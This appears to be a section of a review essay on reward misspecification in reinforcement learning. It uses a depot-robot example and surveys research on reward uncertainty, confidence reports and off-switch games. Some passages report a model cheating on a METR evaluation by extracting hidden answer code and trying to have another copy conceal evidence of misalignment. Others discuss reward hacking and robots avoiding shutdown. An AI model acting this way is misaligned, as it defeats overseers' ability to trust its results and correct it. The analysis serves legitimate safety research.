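Many rewards in such a set differ on paper without affecting what the agent should do. Suppose one candidate gives the robot 20 points when it enters the yard and takes them back when it leaves. Every complete crossing has the same return as before. This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which adds a term to each step's reward:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

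Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the weight given to later rewards, set to 1 for the robot. Over a run, the added terms cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting situation, so all policies keep the same ranking.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep only one reward from each group of such duplicates. They prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged once the constant is set to zero. Removing the duplicates helps by making the search easier. The inner loop uses a limited number of runs to estimate which change to the reward would hurt the agent most, and random errors in those estimates push it from one duplicate to another. In a small grid world, a steady share of the ordinary method's updates went into moving between duplicates,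 and removing them led to a policy with a clearly better worst case.

For harder tasks, a neural network learns which part of the reward is shaping, and the program subtracts that part before updating the policy. The researchers tested this in eight environments, including simulated walking robots, two Atari games and a robot hand that manipulates a pen. Average returns rose by 17.6% with reward sets linked to the entropy bonus and by 39.0% with reward sets linked to a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

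The 39.0% figure comes from averaging raw scores, which range from about −6 to about 6,000 across environments. The average of the eight percentage gains is 34%, and four of the eight are below 20%. More importantly, these scores measure return under the original reward. They are good evidence that the agents learned the task specified by that reward better, but they don't show that the agents were safer when the reward function was wrong.

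In a second test, which comes closer to that question, the researchers randomly shifted the rewards during training so that walking backward could also earn reward, then scored the agents on the original reward. With the largest shifts, the two-legged robot Walker2d scored −188 with the new method and −260 with the ordinary one. The score fell each time they added back some of the removed shaping, so the improvement seems to come from removing duplicates. But the same robot scored about 2,900 to 3,400 without shifts, so neither method produced a robot that could do the task under the largest shifts.

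### Treating the written reward as evidence

A set of possible reward functions doesn't show how likely each one is. To estimate that, the agent needs evidence, and the reward function its designers wrote is a good first source. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the agent should treat this function, which the designers wrote with particular situations in mind, as an observation about what they want.

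Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Its designer tests it on grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. A reward that penalises lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour in her tests, so the fact that she left it out tells the robot nothing about whether she minds lava. The key assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment:

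P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended return of the resulting behaviour in training)

The setting β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each intended reward.

The original depot shows why the training environment matters. There, the yard was worth 70 points under the written reward, or 40 if each hard-braking incident should carry a 30-point penalty. The outer path was worth 60. Suppose the manager is equally likely to have wanted the penalty or not, and the engineers chose between a reward with the penalty and one without it.

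If the engineers tested the robot with dummy forklifts, no driver had to brake during the tests, and both rewards would have sent the robot through the yard for a return of 70. The engineers could have written either one, so the probability that the manager wants the penalty stays at 50%. The route through the yard then has an expected return of 55, and the robot takes the outer path.

If the engineers had tested with real drivers, leaving out a penalty that the manager wanted would have produced a crossing worth 40 to her instead of an outer-path run worth 60. With β = 0.1, they would make that mistake 12% of the time, and they would leave the penalty out 73% of the time if she did not want it. The probability that she wants it therefore falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or about 14%. Crossing the yard is then worth about 66 on average, more than the 60 for the outer path, so the robot crosses.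 The robot is right to trust the same written reward more after the more realistic test.

This calculation is easy with two possible written rewards, but with many, the computer would have to work out the behaviour each one would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut. The agent works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. They report that agents that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning did much better than agents that took the reward literally. The tests used a grid world called Lavaland. In the harder versions, the designer had built no lava detector, so the agent had to recognise that the raw sensor readings were unfamiliar.

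A robot can do this only if its sensors detect the harm. If braking drivers didn't show up in the depot robot's camera image or other inputs, no candidate reward could penalize them. The robot also has to know where its reward was tested, and it needs a starting probability for each candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes little else about the possible rewards, but the starting probabilities are already a strong assumption, because a reward that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

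Removing duplicate rewards is compatible with inverse reward design, which keeps rewards that lead to the same behaviour in some places but not others. For example, it keeps rewards both with and without a lava penalty, because they lead to the same behaviour only where there is no lava. Two rewards that differ only by a shaping term rank policies the same way everywhere, so discarding one of them loses nothing.

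### Learning from what people do

Other methods apply the same rule to different evidence. The agent infers the reward from demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning, and from people's choices between two options in preference learning.

Suppose the robot has the same three candidates and sees an experienced worker wheel a parcel along the outer path. Under A or B, this choice would be a mistake that loses 20 points, which someone with β = 0.1 makes about 12% of the time. Under C, she would almost certainly choose this path. This one observation raises the probability of C from 10% to about 48%, and the yard's average return falls to about 18.

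The result depends heavily on β. If the worker is much less consistent, with β = 0.01, the probability of C rises only to about 16%. She may also have taken the outer path for a reason unrelated to any of the rewards, such as wanting to talk to a colleague. The robot would then become more certain of C without good evidence. If C were not on the list, the robot would attribute her choice to carelessness and keep crossing the walkway.

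### Comparing the candidates fairly

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that an agent with several candidate reward functions can look for the worst reward in each situation separately or over a whole trajectory. Suppose one of the robot's candidates deducts 40 points in the first half of the yard and another deducts 40 in the second half. A run through both halves loses 40 points under either candidate, but it loses 80 if the robot uses the worst candidate at each step, even though no candidate includes both penalties. Choosing the worst candidate at each step makes planning simpler but adds caution that the evidence doesn't support.

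The same paper mentions comparing each reward with a baseline, which prevents a constant added to one reward function from changing the robot's choice. Suppose the engineers add a reward D, which is the written reward minus 200 points on every run. D ranks the two routes as A does, but it gives the yard a return of −110 and the outer path −130, which become their worst cases. The robot now chooses the yard, and C no longer affects the choice. If the robot instead measures every return relative to the outer path, the outer path always scores 0, while the yard scores 20 under A, B and D and −130 under C. The robot then chooses the outer path again because its worst case is better.

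### Discounting rewards the agent is unsure of

An agent can also be cautious without listing any alternative rewards. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's score when an ensemble of Q-networks disagrees about its value or when human annotators disagree about its reward. With the settings used in the experiments, the formula is

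score = average value / (1 + disagreement between networks + disagreement between annotators)

Both disagreements are standard deviations. If the networks agree about the yard but the annotators' scores have a standard deviation of 45, the yard's score is 75 / (1 + 45), or about 1.6. The outer path's score stays at 70.

The formula's ranking of options can depend on the units of reward. If the engineers divided every reward by 1,000, the yard would score 0.075 / 1.045 = 0.072 and beat the outer path's 0.070. Uncertainty also makes an action with a negative value look better. An action worth −60 with a disagreement of 5 scores −10. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score apply only to positive values.

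The method assumes, as Singha states explicitly, that uncertainty sets an upper limit on how wrong the reward can be. The limit may rise with disagreement among the annotators or among the networks, but the method protects an agent only if the limit is low where everyone agrees. This condition fails for the hard-braking penalty. Nobody thought of the penalty, so the annotators would all give the crossing a good score and the networks would all learn to value it, yet the reward would be off by 30 points.

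In the main experiment, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step. Three trap squares gave 4 points per visit, although the true objective penalised them. Over the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary DQN visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Agents trained with three other methods that limit risky policies or updates visited the traps about as often as the DQN. One of these methods lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, but the traps become familiar to an agent that visits them about forty times per episode.

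Average reward fell from 165.9 to 1.2. Much of that drop was intended, since the DQN had earned its points from the traps. However, 274 visits over 100 episodes add about 11 points per episode, and the steps in an episode, at most 80, subtract no more than 8. The agent would therefore have averaged about 3 points even if it had never reached the goal. An average of 1.2 suggests that it avoided the traps but hardly ever reached the goal.

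The results on a smaller grid are hard to reconcile. The agent's observed return was 9.1, roughly what it would receive for walking straight to the goal. Its true return was −4.0, exactly what it would receive for wandering for 40 steps without reaching it. Singha gives the gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but these figures differ by 13.1.

Singha also tested the method on Walker2d. The new agent's return stayed at about 110, while agents trained by standard methods peaked at about 350. Singha interprets the peaks as exploits of the simulator, and takes 110 as a typical return for sound walking because separate agents with a penalty for jerky movements scored about 108. But agents trained by Liu and colleagues scored between about 2,700 and 3,600 on the same task. Unless the two papers scale returns differently, 350 is a low score that an agent could reach without exploiting the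 simulator, and 110 may just be poor walking.

The strongest reason for doubt is how Singha simulated the annotators. One of the three gave much noisier scores in trap squares than anywhere else, so Singha had built the uncertainty into the harmful squares. According to the paper's appendix, all three annotators' scores were also centred on the true reward. If so, an agent trained on their average could have learned to avoid the traps without measuring uncertainty, and a comparison with such an agent would have been useful.

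### When the models share a mistake

Engineers who learn the reward from human feedback can train an ensemble of reward models and score each action pessimistically, usually by the lowest prediction or by the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They hope that if one model overrates a behaviour, at least one other will not.

The main objection is that the models can all make the same mistake, as the robot's Q-networks did on the first rainy day. If five reward models learn from staff ratings of videos in which the walkway was empty, they might score a crossing at 88, 90, 90, 91 and 91. Pessimism uses the lowest score, 88, which is only 2 points below the average, although the manager would score the crossing at −60.

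In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that the average predictions of an ensemble of reward models were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. They suspected this was because all the members started from the same pre-trained language model.

Two papers from 2023 found that ensembles could still help. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported that pessimistic scoring greatly reduced how much a language model exploited its reward model. They measured the exploitation by using a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so the test could not reveal the larger model's own mistakes, such as a harm it failed to detect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles did better when their members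 had been pre-trained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases every member had the same weakness.

Singha's experiments are consistent with this, though they used ensembles of Q-networks. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting by the networks' disagreement alone reduced it to 4, and adding the annotators' disagreement reduced it to about zero. Singha attributes this to the networks coming to agree on the wrong reward while the annotators keep disagreeing. That makes sense, because each visit to a trap gives 4 points, so more visits can only strengthen the networks' agreement. However, Singha programmed the annotators to keep disagreeing, and real annotators may not.

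Separate pre-training removes one source of shared error, but the models still learn from the same people. If all the staff who rated the videos work days, five separately pre-trained models will not learn what matters to the night shift.

### Training on many rewards at once

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different response to uncertainty about the reward. Its method, ROSA, trains an agent on a distribution of reward functions and encourages it to vary its behaviour. The agent samples a few actions, and each candidate reward function scores all of them. The objective is the average of the best scores under each reward function.

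If several rewards are equally likely and each accepts a single different answer, the best policy under this objective gives all those answers equally often. Under ordinary training, always giving any one of them would do just as well. The main aim is variety, for instance in a language model's answers, but the researchers also tested whether ROSA works with unreliable rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on competition mathematics problems with eight judges for each problem. A judge gave 1 point to an answer that matched its own and 0 to any other. Only six, three or one of the eight judges had the right answer, and the model was not told which. The researchers report that ROSA held up better than ordinary training and than both pessimistic scores that Coste and colleagues used. ROSA also did better on a set of newer competition problems, but the measure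 gave credit if any of several attempts was right, which suits a method designed for variety.

The setup was hard on the pessimistic scores. If two of the eight judges have a wrong answer, every possible answer gets a 0 from someone. The lowest score is then always 0, and the model has nothing to learn from. Subtracting the standard deviation causes a stranger problem. With three correct judges out of eight, the right answer scores

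0.375 − 0.484 = −0.109

while an answer that no judge accepts scores 0 − 0 = 0. Pessimism therefore teaches the model to prefer answers that everyone rejects. Real reward models give graded scores and agree more often, so the comparison probably exaggerates ROSA's advantage.

Whether the judges make the same mistake also matters. If three of eight judges have the right answer and the other five each have a different wrong one, the right answer has the most support. But if the five share one wrong answer, that answer has more support than the right one, and ROSA will favour it too.

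ROSA would be a poor choice for the depot. If the robot samples two routes and each of the three candidate rewards counts only the better one, the best policy is to go through the yard about 58% of the time. Under C, a harmful crossing doesn't lower the score as long as the other sampled run takes the outer path. Counting only the better run is reasonable for a language model whose user can read several answers and keep the best, but a robot can't undo a run over the walkway.

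### The price of caution

Critics say worst-case methods are too cautious, and the three-reward example partly supports them. If the engineers lowered the probability of C from 10% to 0.1%, the yard would be worth 89.85 points on average. A worst-case robot would still take the outer path, losing almost 20 points per run to avoid a penalty that almost certainly doesn't exist. A longer list of candidate reward functions is also more likely to include one that rules out any useful action.

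The robot could drop very unlikely candidate reward functions, or average over the worst part of the distribution instead of using only its worst point. If C had a probability of 0.1%, the average over the worst half would be 89.7, so the robot would cross the yard. But a fixed probability cutoff ignores the size of the harm. If C's penalty were 150,000 points, the same 0.1% probability would lower the yard's average return to −60, and a robot that had dropped C would leave this loss out of its estimate.

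An agent can also limit its caution to situations where it has reason to doubt its reward function. In Lavaland, an agent using inverse reward design can behave normally on grass and dirt, where the designer tested her reward, and be cautious only on lava. Singha similarly argues for discounting each reward by its own uncertainty instead of applying the same pessimism everywhere. But the discount can be too strong. At more than five times the setting used in Singha's main experiments, the agent explored less and had lower returns.

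Part of the lost reward may also come from how engineers carry out worst-case training, as the gains from removing duplicates suggest. But a better search won't recover the 20 points the robot gives up by taking the outer path. It loses them on every run until it learns which reward the manager meant.

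## Comparing uncertainty reports with protection against wrong rewards

The robot loses 20 points on every run when it is cautious about the reward, but not when it reports its confidence. To report, it only has to display a number while keeping to its usual route. Even an accurate confidence report can't replace that caution, because it predicts only what the reward counts.

### A correct forecast of the wrong event

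Suppose the manager meant reward C, which deducts 150 points for driving over the pedestrian walkway, but the engineers trained the robot on the reward they wrote. The forklifts stop for the robot, so it never crashes, but a wheel jams near the drop-off point on 2% of crossings. Before each run, the robot reports a 98% chance of delivery. It delivers 980 parcels in 1,000 crossings, so the report is perfectly calibrated, but it drives over the walkway on every crossing.

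If the manager counts a run as successful only when the robot delivers the parcel and stays off the walkway, the success rate is zero and the calibration error is 0.98, although the robot and its forecasts haven't changed. A calibration test would reveal the problem only if someone defined success that way, and the people who define success are probably the engineers who left the walkway out of the reward.

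More accurate forecasts wouldn't help either. If the robot's forecasts were less accurate and it sometimes reported 60%, a supervisor who takes over below 85% would drive those runs herself and might avoid the walkway.

### How the scoring rule changes measured ability

An evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows how much the definition of success can matter. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

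The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on how METR counts attempts that involved cheating.

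| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

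The interval of 5 to 40 hours includes neither of the other two estimates. It reflects uncertainty about the result under one scoring rule, not about which rule is right. The robot's 98% has the same limitation.

METR measured what the model could do, not how confident it was. But if engineers trained a success predictor on scores that counted cheating as success, it would learn to predict whether the model passes, honestly or by cheating. It could be well calibrated and still give high confidence to tasks on which the model cheats.

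### Why the user-intent factor has no formula

The FaMSeC scheme for self-confidence reports includes a factor for alignment with the user's intent, which Israelsen divides into correctness and coverage.

Correctness is whether the agent's preferences among actions match the user's. Israelsen suggests engineers could measure it by adapting inverse reinforcement learning and comparing the inferred reward with the written one. If the user prefers the outer path and the written reward favours the yard, the correctness score should be low.

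Coverage is whether the agent's description of the task includes everything relevant. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish an empty walkway from one with a person on it, no reward based on those sensors could penalise only the dangerous crossings. Israelsen knows of no technique for measuring coverage.

If the robot's model leaves out pedestrians, none will appear in its simulated crossings. Israelsen says a coverage score should rise when a relevant fact is added to the description, fall when one is removed, and be the same for two descriptions that are equivalent for the task. These requirements are sensible, but applying the first two requires already knowing which facts are relevant. Israelsen speculates that language models might one day help by interviewing users about their goals.

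A low score on one FaMSeC factor can cast doubt on the others, but Israelsen warns that this protection is limited because most of the data still come from the agent's own version of the task. A display that shows four good scores but leaves out user intent could also make a supervisor think someone has checked everything.

### Showing people the reward

People may notice a wrong reward if they can see what it favours. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that people can teach an agent more efficiently if they understand where its model of the reward is incomplete.

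Even specialists find it hard to judge a reward function from its definition. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports that RL practitioners chose the better reward function 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and that 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of example behaviour agreed with a person's, they were right 93% of the time. Adding a visual display raised this only to 95%, but most participants preferred having it, and a common complaint was that the score alone was not enough.

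This kind of score can reveal only mistakes that affect the examples. If the manager ranks a yard crossing below an outer-path run but the written reward ranks it above, the score will fall only if her examples include a yard crossing.

Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals a wrong reward by training agents on different rewards and asking people to identify each agent's goal. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this test and suggests including goals that seem irrational to people. The test would have suited the Frogger study, where the scoring could not show whether viewers had noticed a wrong reward.

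### A robot that says which part of the reward is unclear

A confidence report can also be about the reward itself. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. In one example, a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. If she always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at different distances, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

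The method starts with a list of features that might matter and measures how much each varies between demonstrations. Suppose five workers push a cart across the yard. They all walk at about one metre per second, but they pass the parked forklifts at distances of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 metres. The workers probably controlled their speed but may have ignored the distance. Features have different scales, so the program compares each variance with the variance in simulated runs where agents either control that feature or ignore it.

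The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. When it learns the reward, it weights the old and new demonstrations differently for each feature. Merker and colleagues evaluated the method in simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm. They report that the robot recovered the intended reward significantly better with targeted questions than with random questions or passively collected demonstrations.

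This is closer to what the depot needs than a delivery percentage, because the manager's answer can change the reward. But the robot can't ask about a feature that is missing from its list, and it may overlook one that never varies. Every worker who crosses the yard goes over the walkway, so the demonstrations don't vary in a way that would suggest anything is unclear.

### Judging whether an update helped

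After the engineers retrain the robot on someone's feedback, that person has to decide whether the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this decision in *Assessing Policy Updates*, with 280 people and RL agents that collected coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava.

In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and corrected its actions. The program then picked the pre-trained policy that best matched their corrections. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group got every update automatically.

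The researchers judged each update by its average score over 18 boards. When an update was harmful, people chose correctly 72.7% of the time if they had seen the board with the largest difference, but only 42.0% of the time, worse than chance, if they had seen the board they corrected. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps, even though they had told participants that updates could make the agent worse.

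That explanation is plausible, but the display may also have misled people. Some updates improved the agent on the corrected board but made it worse overall, so people could judge what they saw correctly and still give the wrong answer. In the control group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board and 65% helped on average over all 18 boards. The significance tests for the overall comparison also seem to treat each person's judgements as independent, although one person could make as many as five.

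Satisfaction with the explanations was about the same in all three groups, so researchers could not have identified the best display from a satisfaction questionnaire. In a final round, people could let the agent play for their bonus. Those who had seen the largest differences chose this most often, but the result was significant only when compared with the random-board group.

The researchers had also told participants how many points each ball was worth and how many the agent lost for entering lava. The program used the same values to find the board with the largest difference. At the depot, nobody has written down the true reward, and a program that used the engineers' version would not account for the walkway. It would be safer to choose situations where the old and new robots behave most differently, regardless of reward, and let the manager decide which behaviour she prefers.

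### When the robot should let someone stop it

A person who notices a problem still needs to be able to stop the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses whether a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

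Suppose the outer path is closed again, leaving aside the jammed wheel. As under the three candidate rewards, crossing is worth 90 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 75 on average. Staying in place is worth 0.

Letting a perfect judge decide: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

Waiting is worth 6 points more because it avoids a 60-point loss one time in ten. In general, with a perfect judge, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of

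(chance that the plan is good) × (average benefit if it is good)

(chance that the plan is bad) × (average harm if it is bad)

In this example, waiting for the person's decision is worth 81, which is 6 more than acting immediately. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. It comes from the information her decision gives about the plan. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time instead, regardless of the plan's worth, waiting would be worth only 37.5.

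Real supervisors make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with the same probability *e* whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

81(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 81 − 87*e*

This is more than 75 only if *e* is below about 6.9%. Because most crossings are good, wrongly stopping a given percentage of them lowers the score much more than missing the same percentage of harmful ones. Waiting for a supervisor who misses half of the harmful crossings but never stops a good one is worthwhile, because it gives 78 points. Waiting for one who catches every harmful crossing but stops 8% of the good ones gives only 74.5 points, so the agent does better not to wait.

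Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the same payoffs, waiting would stop being worthwhile once she blocked about 6% of good crossings and allowed about 14% of harmful ones.

A good report can help by reducing her error rate. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 72.3, so the robot does better by going ahead. If a map showing the route over the walkway cuts her errors to 4%, waiting is worth 77.5. The delivery percentage probably wouldn't reduce her errors, because it is 98% whichever reward she has in mind.

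*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The example of the supervisor with a 10% error rate shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough to make the robot leave the switch working.

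Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty about the reward matches the evidence, because too little makes it hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective. So the robot's beliefs need to be calibrated too. Their calibration is much harder to test than a delivery forecast's, because nobody observes the true reward after each run.

### When the robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong

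The robot calculates the value of waiting from its own beliefs. If it gives reward C a probability of 1% when the right figure is 10%, it will wait only for a supervisor whose error rate is below about 0.7%. If its list of possible rewards doesn't include C, it expects every crossing to be worth 90 and treats any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes this objection with an example. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the harmful outcome at +54. The robot then carries out the risky plan whatever the person says, and half the time she loses 50 points. Averaged over all cases, this loss is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points she could gain at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can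 decide whether to obey it. Carey says that, with a small change to the example, wrong starting beliefs about the reward (a wrong prior) would cause the same problem.

Suppose the engineers instead program the robot to shut down on command, regardless of what it calculates. The person can then ask for the safe plan and press the switch if the robot does something else. She gets 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

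This works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. A faulty robot that expects 54 points has a reason to take a route where the command doesn't reach it. Engineers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then it would also shut down when nothing was wrong. They could match the reward to what it expected from continuing, but then even a small benefit from avoiding the switch would lead it to do so. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove or bypass it. He thinks this is feasible but leaves unsolved how to ensure the system has no such incentive.

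The depot can follow the first part of this advice by installing an emergency stop that cuts power to the wheels. The robot has only learned routes, so it is unlikely to work out how to avoid the button. Carey's remaining problem concerns more capable agents that can plan ways to avoid being stopped.

### Where to start

Plaut argues that no reward designed or learned in advance can settle every unfamiliar situation. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there. The robot's training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Engineers could add vases to the training data, but they can't cover everything, especially as the world keeps changing. He therefore wants agents to recognise when they are uncertain, then ask for help or act cautiously.

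That wouldn't catch the walkway problem, because the robot drove over the walkway throughout training and nothing about it is unfamiliar. Plaut says his agenda doesn't cover problems already present in training, even those that testers missed.

Plaut also concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. This concern is realistic, since the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Plaut's answer is to make agents uncertain about their true objective during training, so that they have a reason to ask. But this is also a form of protection against a wrong reward, and Carey's objection applies to it.

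*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* starts with the reward and examines how different two rewards can be before maximising one leads to bad results under the other, which learning methods get close enough to avoid this, and how badly those methods fail when their assumptions about people are slightly wrong. The last question also matters for agents that ask for help. At the depot, one worker's choice of route raised the robot's probability for reward C to either 48% or 16%, depending on how consistent the robot assumed she was.

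Measuring the numerical distance between rewards doesn't answer the first question. Reward D was 200 points away from the written reward on every run but ranked the routes the same way. Two rewards can also be almost identical but recommend opposite routes, as when one gives the yard 70.01 and the outer path 70, and the other gives the yard 70 and the outer path 70.01.

The agenda's author wants guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions, and thinks that with more attention the field could have something like a mathematical theory of the problem within one to three years. That seems optimistic, since the theory would have to cope with inaccurate models of human behaviour. The theory also would not stop the CoinRun agent from running past the coin because, as the author acknowledges, it would not address inner alignment, the problem of whether an agent pursues the goal its reward describes.

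Plaut is right that engineers can't foresee every situation, but an agent that asks for help still needs a reliable way to learn from the answer. If a harm was present throughout training, as in the walkway example, the robot has no reason to ask about it, so engineers have to work on the reward first.

### Which measure catches which failure

| Failure | Depot example | What could catch it | What would miss it |
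|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck at a known rate | A forklift pulls out on 10% of crossings | A calibrated chance of delivery | Reward uncertainty, if every candidate treats a crash the same way |
| Overconfidence | The robot reports 90%, but only 80% of runs succeed | A calibration test on new runs | The robot's own report |
| New conditions | The first rainy day | A request for help, if the sensors register the change | Confidence based only on dry runs |
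| Wrong goal learned from a correct reward | The drop-off point moves, and the robot drives to the old one | A help trigger tested with moved drop-off points | Checking the written reward |
| Harm included in the candidate rewards | The walkway, once the engineers have thought of C | Caution about the reward, or a question to the manager | The chance of delivery |
| Harm nobody listed | Drivers brake hard | A person who watches the runs or notices the missing penalty | Both the chance of delivery and uncertainty over the listed rewards |
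| Cheating | The robot triggers the delivery sensor without a parcel | A check on how runs succeeded | A success rate that counts these runs |
| Harmful update | The retrained robot does better on one route and worse elsewhere | A comparison where the two versions differ most | A replay of the route that someone corrected |

Researchers don't seem to have compared confidence reports directly with protection against wrong rewards, though such an experiment could exist under another name. The newer CoinRun experiments come closest, because their agent had a wrong goal. The more sophisticated detectors did no better there than random requests. Plaut suspects this is because moving one small coin is a subtler change than they usually have to find. But the experiments included no agent that was uncertain about its reward, and the expert was another program.

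In a direct comparison, people would supervise some robots with the right reward and some with a wrong one, without knowing which was which. Some robots would display a calibrated chance of delivery, some would act cautiously in case their reward was wrong, some would do both, and some would do neither. Researchers would score every run by the intended reward and subtract a penalty for the supervisor's time.

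Researchers should also report the results for right and wrong rewards separately. If the outer path is open, the wheels work normally and nobody steps in, a robot that only displays its confidence earns 90 per run when the written reward is right and −60 when the manager meant C. A worst-case robot earns 70 either way. An overall average would therefore depend mostly on how many robots they gave the wrong reward.
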